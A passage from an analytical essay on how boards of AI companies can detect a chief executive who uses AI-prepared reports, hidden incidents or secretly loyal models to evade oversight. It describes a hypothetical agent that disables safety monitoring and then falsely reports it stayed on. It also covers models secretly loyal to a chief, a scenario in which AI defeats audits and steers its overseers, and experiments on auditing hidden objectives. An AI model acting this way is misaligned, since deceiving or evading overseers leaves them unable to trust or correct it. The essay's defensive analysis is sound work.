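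Managers may also learn what directors are likely to ask. AICD describes a possible feedback loop in which directors' questions to their own AI tools help train the system that prepares their board papers. Larcker and colleagues expect executives to rehearse presentations with AI and ask it for the biggest weaknesses in their arguments. The answers can help an honest chief executive improve the plan, but they can also help a dangerous one reword the presentation without fixing the plan.

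Every summary leaves things out, and a second AI system can find only some of the gaps. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Using AI in the Boardroom* (2025) suggests that directors use AI to highlight information missing from their papers. This could work well when the papers contain a clue to what is missing, such as a mention of a figure that managers promised at the last meeting, but it can't reveal an incident that no paper hints at. One director quoted in AICD's *Inside the quirky new ways boards are using AI* avoids AI summaries partly because AI "can't see what's not on the page".

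Who can rerun the report also matters. AICD notes that many AI tools are partly random, so the same request can produce different answers. Someone could generate a report five times and send the board the mildest version, much as a chief in the theory of report design can choose a favourable test. A director who can rerun the request would notice the variation, but asking management to rerun it would reveal what the director is interested in, as happens when directors arrange staff interviews through the chief.

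Finally, someone can retrain the system, which changes what it tends to include even if its instructions stay the same. This could happen without any intent to mislead the board. If managers approve the drafts that raise the fewest awkward questions, and the company trains the system on those approvals, the system's reports may become blander every quarter. A board could test for this by keeping a private set of old incidents, including some that sounded minor but proved serious, and checking after each update that the system still reports them.

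Most companies buy their AI from a supplier, so their chief executives have only limited power over how it is trained. The chief executive of a frontier AI company may control the reporting system, the model inside it and the staff who train that model.

### An example in which every sentence is true

Suppose the fictional AI company records 400 incidents in a quarter. Its reporting system ranks them by customer-hours, the number of customers affected multiplied by how long each problem lasted, and sends the board the top ten. The report reads:

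"The company recorded 400 incidents this quarter, down from 460. Ten of them caused 91% of the disruption to customers. The team has resolved all ten. No incident exposed customer data."

The incident ranked sixtieth involved someone in the chief executive's office who borrowed an administrator's account and ran an unreleased model for six nights with its usage records switched off. This took computing power away from the public service and slowed it for 400 customers for an hour each. Those 400 customer-hours were 0.04% of the one million customer-hours of disruption.

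The board's report contains no error. A longer report might not help, because even a list of the top fifty incidents would omit this one. If a director asked about the other 390 incidents, the system could truthfully answer that they caused 9% of the disruption.

The result depends on the ranking rule:

| Rule for ranking the 400 incidents | Place of the misuse |
|---|---|
| Customer-hours lost | 60th |
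| Cost of repairs | 212th |
| Power of the account involved | 1st |

A dangerous chief executive could hide problems from the board just by leaving the rule in place. The company may have adopted it without meaning to hide anything. A business that sells a service has good reason to rank problems by their effect on customers, and it may have done so for years.

Directors who read 20 of the 400 incidents at random would have a 5% chance of finding this one. They would do better to ask for every incident that involved a staff account, whatever its effect on customers. If there were 31 of these, a director could read them all in an afternoon. Because the request covers a whole category, it would also reveal less about what the directors are looking for than a question about the chief executive's office would.

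### Misleading reports without a dishonest chief

AI can mislead a board even when the chief executive is honest. Suppose the fictional AI company asks an agent to speed up a slow test run. The agent treats this as permission to switch off part of the safety monitoring, then reports that the monitoring stayed on.

If a company compiled its board report on monitoring from such agents' accounts of their own work, the chief executive could pass on a false statement in good faith. Asking the agent again would not be a reliable check. A separate record of changes to the monitoring settings would be a better check, if the agent could not edit it.

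Simpler errors are already common. Larcker and colleagues note that AI systems make arithmetic mistakes and don't always indicate when they lack an answer. People may be slow to catch these errors because the writing is fluent. Directors who are used to questioning which facts a chief executive presents may find it harder to question a machine that seems to have no stake in the result.

A dishonest chief could use this unreliability as an excuse. If directors later discovered the sixtieth incident, the chief could blame the system for leaving it out, and that might be true. Boards can limit this excuse by continuing to have a named executive sponsor each paper. The sponsor would answer for what the AI system omitted as well as what it wrote.

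### Fewer people who could speak up

Much of what OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 came from people, such as Murati and the employee who mentioned the test in India. Companies that give more of their work to AI agents will have fewer employees in a position to tell directors what they know.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, makes the argument about governments as well as companies. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to help. If AI systems that obeyed one person could do those jobs, that person would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. A project without human workers would also have no potential whistleblowers.

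This protection could shrink quickly. Suppose, for example, that each employee who knows about a chief executive's plan has a 10% chance of telling a director, regardless of what the others do.

| Employees who know | Chance that at least one tells a director |
|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 10% |

Employees influence one another, and each may be less likely to speak up as the group shrinks, because a source in a small group is easier to identify.

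AI agents could in principle be better witnesses than employees. They have no salary or shares to lose, and the company can keep a record of everything they do. Forethought recommends that AI systems used for research refuse to help anyone get around security. A company could also have them alert the independent directors when they receive such a request.

How useful an AI agent's alerts are to the board depends on who can change the agent. A chief executive with enough control over it could switch the alerts off, whereas suppressing an employee's report means bribing, threatening or dismissing a person who may then sue or talk to a newspaper. The board would also need staff to investigate alerts, because agents might send so many mistaken ones that directors stop reading them.

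### Secret loyalties

If the AI system itself favoured the chief executive, they might not have to interfere with individual reports. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve its stated users. Forethought distinguishes this from open loyalty, in which a system obeys a leader because its published rules require it to. Directors can read those rules and object to an open loyalty, but reading them won't reveal a secret one.

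Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most dangerous source of secret loyalties, especially once AI systems have replaced their staff. A chief executive could then have those systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her without any other person knowing, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. Forethought cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, as evidence that the idea is more than speculation. But its wider argument about coups, published in April 2025, concerns AI far more capable than the systems of that time.

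A secretly loyal reporting system would be particularly hard for a board to detect. It could report accurately on sales, outages and ordinary safety tests, and mislead only on the few subjects that threatened the chief executive. Directors who checked 50 of its statements might find them all correct. Its instructions would also look normal, because the chief executive would not have to mention the loyalty in them.

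The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, has written a scenario showing how a chief executive could quietly take over, though it is not a prediction. In July 2027, the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. AI systems already do most of the company's research, and others watch for suspicious activity and alert human staff. The chief executive has private access to a model that nobody monitors. He tells a few compliant employees that he is investigating a security threat, and they give him the permissions he lacks. The company's next AI systems are secretly loyal to him.

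The government later creates an oversight committee, but its members take advice from the company's AI, which discourages them from seeking more control over it. The heads of rival companies are suspicious and win the right to examine OpenBrain's AI with their own systems. By then the AI can recognise and defeat their tests, which find nothing wrong. OpenBrain's board of directors plays no part in the story.

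The scenario assumes that one company has a clear lead, that its chief executive wants power, that developers can give AI the goals they intend, and that they can't reliably check what goals it has. These are strong assumptions, and the authors admit that the last two are in tension, since it is hard to be sure of instilling a goal that nobody can verify. An AI that seemed loyal to the chief executive might be deceiving them too, and that risk could deter some people from trying to build one.

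Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. These are personal guesses, and they vary tenfold because there is so little evidence. The scenario is more useful for showing how oversight can fail. The committee fails because it relies on advice from the system it is supposed to oversee, and a board could fail in the same way long before AI was capable enough for the rest of the scenario to happen.

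### Can an audit find a hidden aim?

To test whether audits can find a model's hidden aim, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Trenton Bricken and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used to train it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that found it could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only ask the model questions.

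Anthropic researchers later had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent identified the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. These results also date from 2025, so they may understate what newer auditing systems can do, though the models that auditors examine have become more capable too.

The experiments were easier than a real audit in some ways. The human teams knew they were in an exercise, and nobody in charge of the company was trying to obstruct them. The experiments also did not test for hidden loyalty to a person, which might show itself only in rare situations. Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

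Suppose a board thinks there is a 1% chance that its reporting system is secretly loyal to the chief executive. It orders an audit that catches 42% of such systems and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 0.6%. If the audit caught 90% of such systems, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.1%. A board should therefore ask auditors both whether they found a hidden aim in the company's model and how often they find hidden aims planted as a test.

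Auditors also need access that the chief executive may be able to refuse. Forethought recommends that they examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. A chief executive could object, correctly, that these are the company's most valuable secrets. The board could protect them by having the auditors work on the company's premises. An audit limited to querying the model would be much weaker.

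### Could AI free boards from management?

Some scholars expect AI to make boards more independent. Kamalnath (2020), in *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence*, observes that independent directors have too little time to read their board papers and are often reluctant to challenge people they regard as friends. An AI system could pick out the important facts and offer a view that was not "beholden" to the chief executive. A hesitant director could then cite the system's recommendation instead of raising the disagreement alone.

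Kamalnath compares this with an AI system that suggested cancer treatments to doctors. The system sometimes made unsafe recommendations, but it gave the studies behind each suggestion, so doctors could judge it for themselves. She wants boards to use AI the same way, as an adviser that gives its reasons, while directors make the decisions. *AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that AI could finally let boards provide informed and independent oversight. Zhaoyi Li goes further in a proposal discussed on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), which would give AI systems seats and votes as independent directors because they have no careers or friendships to protect.

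*Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (Enriques and Zetzsche, 2020) argues that such hopes wrongly compare a perfect machine with flawed human beings. A machine reflects the interests of the people who choose and control it. If managers buy the software, suppliers will design it to please managers. The executives in charge of technology usually report to the chief executive or the finance chief. Enriques and Zetzsche expect management to go on filtering what directors learn as long as it controls the code and the data behind the board's reports.

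Kamalnath's proposal is open to this objection. In the first use she imagines, management enters the information it would normally give directors, and the system looks for patterns in it. Such a system would help directors assimilate information, which is one of the problems Sharpe describes, but it would not give them access to any more of it. Kamalnath herself warns that technology officers close to top management could let management's bias into the system.

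Enriques and Zetzsche have the stronger argument about who benefits from the technology, and it doesn't depend on their doubts about what AI could do in 2020. But it also implies that AI would help a board that controlled the system itself. Kamalnath gives the example of Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who reportedly brought an AI assistant to Monday meetings to check what his executives told him. The assistant was useful to Benioff because he controlled it and his executives didn't, and a board could use one to check its chief executive in the same way.

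### A system that the board holds

To get such a system, the independent directors would have to choose the supplier, sign the contract and pay from a budget that the chief executive can't cut. They would also need someone other than the company's technology staff to run it, such as the permanent board staff that Nili and Kastiel discuss.

Checking the report with a model from a different supplier reduces the risk that one secretly loyal model both writes and checks it. For similar reasons, Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. But directors of an AI company could hardly send its secrets to a rival's model. They could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on computers the board controls.

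Using a different supplier's AI system does not by itself give the board different information. If both systems receive the same list of the top ten incidents, their reports will agree on those ten and omit the sixtieth. Enriques and Zetzsche also doubt that competition between suppliers will protect boards, because a few large firms tend to dominate software markets and managers have to help adapt the product to the company. The board's staff would therefore have to supervise how the supplier connects the system to the company's records.

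### Reading the original records

In the example, giving the board's system direct read access to the company's records would have the greatest effect. With the full incident log, the board's system could rank the 400 incidents in several ways and find the borrowed account in minutes. Enriques and Zetzsche make a similar point about Wells Fargo, where the signs of fraud were in the sales operation, so monitoring software would have needed access to records at that level.

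AICD's concern about directors becoming managers is a fair objection to unlimited access. Larcker and colleagues add that AI monitoring could produce many warnings, and that ignoring any of them might increase directors' legal liability. A board could limit its access to a few kinds of records that bear on misuse, such as those on safety incidents, use of powerful accounts and work on unreleased models, and ask managers about everything else as usual.

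The board should also keep the chief executive's staff from seeing what directors look up, for example by copying the whole log to its own computers and searching it there.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Read access is of little use if someone can rewrite the records first. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone alters the sixtieth entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The board needs to keep only the most recent fingerprint somewhere the company can't reach. A director who later recalculates the fingerprints up to that point and gets a different result will know that someone has changed the records, though not necessarily who did it.

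This protects an entry only after it has been recorded. Enriques and Zetzsche note that ledgers of this kind make data harder to manipulate but do not ensure that it is accurate. The person in the chief executive's office switched off the model's usage records, so the log would have no entries for those six nights. The board could still identify those nights by comparing the log with records that other people keep. If the data centre's power use stayed high while the log showed no work, someone would have to explain the difference.

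The logging system could also send the board's computer a signal every ten minutes, so that a missing signal would alert the directors that recording had stopped. Equipment failures would cause some false alarms, but a gap of six nights would be hard to explain that way.

### Audits of the reporting system

An outside auditor can examine things directors can't learn from a rival system or a log, such as the AI system's instructions, its training and its rules for ranking incidents. Enriques and Zetzsche suggest that a committee of independent directors oversee contracts with programmers, review the settings of important systems and perhaps have a say in the programmers' pay. They admit that directors will lack information here too, and that examining a finished system has limited value.

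An audit can also go out of date within a day if the company retrains the model after the auditors leave. The auditors could record a digital fingerprint of the model they examined, and the board's staff could check that it matches the model that wrote each new report. The staff would ask about any change, and a major change would prompt a new audit.

None of these safeguards works if the chief executive can quietly cancel it. Forethought wants security at AI companies to hold even against senior executives, and the AI Futures Project wants tamper-proof oversight that covers all employees. A company could require two people, one of whom answers only to the board, to approve any change to the reporting system. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could still remove many safeguards, although no one person could remove some of them, such as government oversight. The board can at least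 have its own staff notified automatically whenever anyone changes the model, cuts off a record or ends an auditor's access.

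## How could a board tell a dangerous chief from a sound one?

Even a board with its own records and staff can't observe what its chief executive intends. Directors have to infer it from evidence, most of which would look much the same whether the chief was sound or dangerous. How much evidence would justify acting is a separate question. Nobody knows how common dangerous chiefs are, so the probabilities in the following examples are illustrative.

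### Reports that share a filter

Suppose directors think there is a 2% chance that their chief is dangerous. Among 10,000 such companies, 200 would have dangerous chiefs and 9,800 sound ones. Each board receives five reports. A report has an 80% chance of being favourable under a sound chief and a 40% chance under a dangerous one. If the reports are independent, all five will be favourable at about 3,211 companies with sound chiefs and two with dangerous ones. A board that receives five favourable reports should therefore lower its estimate from 2% to about 0.06%.

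Now suppose that every dangerous chief can make the five reports look just as they would under a sound chief. Favourable reports are then equally common under both kinds of chief, so the estimate stays at 2%, however many reports of this kind the board receives.

Most boards don't know whether their chief has this much control. If one in ten dangerous chiefs has it, five favourable reports lower the estimated chance that the chief is dangerous to about 0.26%, and further reports cannot bring it below about 0.2%. A single favourable report from a second source would halve the estimate from 0.26% to 0.13%.

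*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found a similar limit in police line-ups. It considered a suspect who has a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up, and whom every witness then picks out. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses nearly always choose the suspect, guilty or not, a court can never be 95% sure of guilt, however many witnesses agree. After the first few, each extra witness who agrees raises the chance that the line-up was biased and lowers the chance that the suspect is guilty.

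An unbroken run of good news can count against a chief executive in the same way. Suppose that the one dangerous chief in ten who controls the reports makes all of them favourable. About 1% of sound chiefs would get 20 favourable reports in a row, so such a run raises the estimated chance that the chief is dangerous from 2% to about 15%. But this assumes that only dangerous chiefs suppress bad news. If one in ten sound chiefs also does it, perhaps to hide missed targets, the estimate stays at about 2%, because the directors can infer that someone is probably filtering their reports but not why.

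### False alarms

Suppose a check flags 80% of dangerous chiefs and 5% of sound ones. Most of the chiefs it flags will still be sound, because sound chiefs far outnumber dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous chiefs | Sound chiefs | Chance that a chief in this group is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chiefs | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged by one check | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Flagged by a second, independent check too | 128 | about 25 | 84% |

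The second flag adds so much only because the two checks are independent. If both relied on the word of the same employee, the chance that a chief flagged twice is dangerous would stay close to 25%. A board that waited for two flags would also miss 72 of the 200 dangerous chiefs.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the danger is rarer. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, who take a lie-detector test. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees fail, it catches only two of the spies. The council assumed a more accurate test than any real polygraph. It advised agencies that use the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. A board could treat the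 first flag on its chief the same way.

Ordinary corporate fraud is common enough for researchers to estimate its frequency. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) does this using the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, when new auditors, journalists and investors examined Andersen's former clients much more closely. Assuming that these companies had been no more fraudulent than others, the extra frauds found show how many normally stay hidden. The paper estimates that only about a third of frauds are ever detected, and that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. On those figures, a company where nobody has found a fraud still has about a 7% chance of having one.

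The data are about 20 years old and include alleged frauds that companies settled out of court. Even so, the figures are a reason not to take much comfort from a clean history.

### Judging a chief by manner

Research suggests that even directors who have known a chief for years would do little better than guess at whether the chief was lying. *In their own words* describes an analysis of 206 experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without training or help. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than novices.

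On those figures, people judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. If a dangerous chief lies about their plans and a sound one tells the truth, a director who thinks the chief is lying should raise their estimate of the chance that the chief is dangerous only slightly, for example from 2% to about 2.4%.

Most of this research concerns lies about things people have already done, whereas a dangerous chief lies about what they mean to do. There is too little research on false intentions to give a typical success rate for detecting them. In one experiment in *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, observers did worse than chance. The paper cites two earlier studies with success rates of 70% or more, but one of them used only two observers.

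Learning the signs of lying may not help much either. *I Told You So!* found that people who knew more about verbal cues were modestly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies. It suggests that questioning may work better when it lets the questioner check answers against independent evidence.

Warning signs in a person's behaviour have a similar weakness. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), an association of fraud examiners' survey of 2,402 cases, found that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one red flag, most often living beyond their means. But the survey has no comparison group of honest colleagues. If, say, 60% of honest executives also show at least one red flag, a board that puts the chance that its chief is a fraudster at 2% should raise it to only about 2.8% after seeing one.

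### Questions and documents

Directors can learn more by asking two people the same question separately. In the invented safety incident, they could ask the chief and the team lead what changed between the first and second tests. The team lead would know that staff had deleted the stray file. An honest chief might not know, but would say so and find out. Honest people also disagree about small details, because they are remembering events rather than repeating an agreed story.

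*Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of people who lied or told the truth together. Prepared liars were often as consistent with one another as truth-tellers, and observers who relied on consistency were right 52.5% to 70% of the time. Unexpected questions worked better. In one study, researchers asked pairs about details such as the layout of a room, and correctly classified 60% to 80% of the pairs by how well their answers agreed.

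*Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) found that unanticipated questions did not raise interviewers' accuracy above chance. This may be because the interviewers relied on their own judgment, while the more successful studies compared answers systematically. Directors should therefore write down both answers and compare them afterwards.

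A dangerous chief can adapt by rehearsing with colleagues. In ordinary fraud, ACFE found that 49% of its cases involved two or more people. The chief could also mislead the team lead, who would then repeat the false account sincerely. Asking again months later may help against rehearsal. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, liars were less consistent and more evasive than truth-tellers when interviewers asked them detailed questions in an unexpected second interview after a long gap.

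Asking for the document behind an assurance is simpler, and it worked for Toner at OpenAI. An honest chief will usually hand over the whole document promptly, including the awkward parts, or explain why there isn't one.

An assurance without proof can even count against a chief if proof would have been easy to supply. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows mathematically that weak evidence for a claim can make a rational person doubt it, because stronger evidence would probably have appeared if the claim were true. Suppose a board asks for proof with every safety assurance, but 10% of sound chiefs and 50% of dangerous ones still send only the assurance. If the board had put the chance that its chief is dangerous at 2%, it should raise that to about 9% after receiving an assurance without proof. This reasoning holds only if the board has made clear that it expects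 proof.

A dangerous chief could send a doctored document, or a genuine one that covers only part of the subject, so directors should get documents from whoever keeps the originals. US regulators failed to do this with Bernard Madoff, a New York financier who paid earlier investors with later investors' money. In 1992, examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted records from the organisation that held shares centrally, but they took copies from Madoff instead of asking the organisation. The commission's inspector general reviewed the failure in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). He thought there was an excellent chance that asking the organisation would have exposed the fraud 16 years before Madoff confessed.

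### Records, audiences and departures

Unannounced samples reveal less to the chief about what the board is looking for than questions and requests do. In the earlier example, someone in the chief's office ran an unreleased model for six nights with its usage records switched off. If the board's staff pick five nights at random from that 30-day month and compare the usage records with the data centre's power use, they have a 70% chance of picking at least one of the six. That chance could fall to zero if the chief knows the dates in advance.

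ACFE found that companies with surprise audits had a median fraud loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 at companies without them, and that their frauds lasted 8 months instead of 16. The audits may not explain the whole difference, because companies that run them probably have other good controls too. Most of the cases involved employees and middle managers, and frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 for ordinary employees.

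An honest chief's records will contain some gaps, most of which have ordinary explanations that someone else can confirm. A dangerous chief might hide work by moving it to an outside supplier's computers, which the board's staff don't sample, so the staff should also sample payments to suppliers.

Directors can also compare the board pack with the papers the company gave investors, regulators, outside evaluators and staff on the same subject. METR found the understatement in Anthropic's August risk report this way. An honest chief will have reasons for the differences, such as keeping trade secrets out of a public document, and will normally give directors the fullest version. It is a bad sign if a regulator knew about a problem that directors didn't. A dangerous chief can avoid contradictions by giving everyone the same false account, but then more people could notice that it is false.

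A board can also count the people who leave without anyone's permission, but the number alone is weak evidence. If a safety team of 40 normally loses 10% of its members a year, directors would expect four departures. About 4% of such teams would lose eight or more by chance, and a rival's higher salaries could have the same effect. An honest chief will let someone who answers to the board interview people as they leave, and their reasons will vary. Because a dangerous chief may keep critics on the payroll but move them to harmless projects, or pay them well to sign a promise of silence, the board should also track transfers and exit agreements.

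The last sign is an attempt to narrow the board's access. A director's login might stop working, private meetings with the head of safety might become yearly instead of quarterly, or an evaluator's new contract might omit a question from the old one. A chief with an honest reason, such as a recent leak, can put it in writing, apply the same rule to other people and offer another way to see the material. But a dangerous chief can narrow access in small steps, each with a respectable reason, and have the head of security propose them. The absence of such attempts is only weak evidence that a chief is sound, since only 12% of the fraudsters in ACFE's survey had seemed controlling or unwilling to share their duties.

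### Small deceptions over many years

A chief can deceive a board in small ways, such as saying that a test ended on Friday when it ended on Monday, overstating how firmly a lawyer approved a plan, or failing to mention an investment. Each has an innocent explanation, and a director who complained about any one of them would seem petty.

Weak evidence can still add up when directors combine it. Suppose that 10% of a sound chief's statements turn out to be wrong, compared with 15% of a dangerous chief's. Over several years, five directors each check eight different statements and find two errors. A director who began with a 2% estimate that the chief is dangerous should raise it only to about 3% based on their own findings. Together, the directors have found ten errors in 40 statements, where they would expect four from a sound chief and six from a dangerous one. If they pool their findings,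 they should raise the estimate from 2% to about 17%.

If the directors had recorded only the ten errors and left out the 30 accurate statements, they would have put the chance at 54%. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten came from one careless assistant, they should count for little more than one error. A chief who merely hides poor results might make as many false statements as a dangerous one, so a long list of errors is better evidence that the chief is unreliable than that the chief is dangerous.

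A board needs a written record to see such a pattern, because directors who leave take their memories with them. For each check, the record should give the question, the exact answer, the evidence the directors compared it with, and the result. Kotz considered recommending that the Securities and Exchange Commission keep a similar log of who decided whether to act on each tip, and why. The commission had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. Its examiners caught him in contradictions but accepted each explanation, even when it was implausible. Two of its offices once ran almost identical examinations of him, and neither knew about the other's until Madoff told one of them.

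A committee that excludes the chief should keep the record, because a chief who is also a director can normally read the board's papers. Its members should write down facts but not speculation about motives, since the notes might be disclosed in a lawsuit.

### The cost of suspicion

A chief who feels tested may share less with the board, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. Even good checks will sometimes wrongly flag a sound chief. If a board runs a check with a 5% false-alarm rate once a year, that chief has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. The National Research Council warned that suspicion after a failed test, or fear of that suspicion, could drive skilled people out of security organisations. An AI company could lose a good chief or senior researchers in the same way.

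The board's staff can check records with less risk of seeming to accuse anyone if they sample every senior executive's records each quarter. When something looks wrong, the directors can first look for an innocent explanation in the records they already hold. They need to confront the chief only if they don't find one, and by then they will have a better idea of what to ask.

Passing a check can also make people too trusting. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors about the commission's examinations to win their confidence. A chief could likewise use a clean audit to persuade directors that further checks are unnecessary. In the false-alarm example, passing the check lowers the chance that a chief is dangerous from 2% to about 0.4%. But if the chief knew exactly what the board would examine and could prepare for it, passing might leave the chance at 2%.
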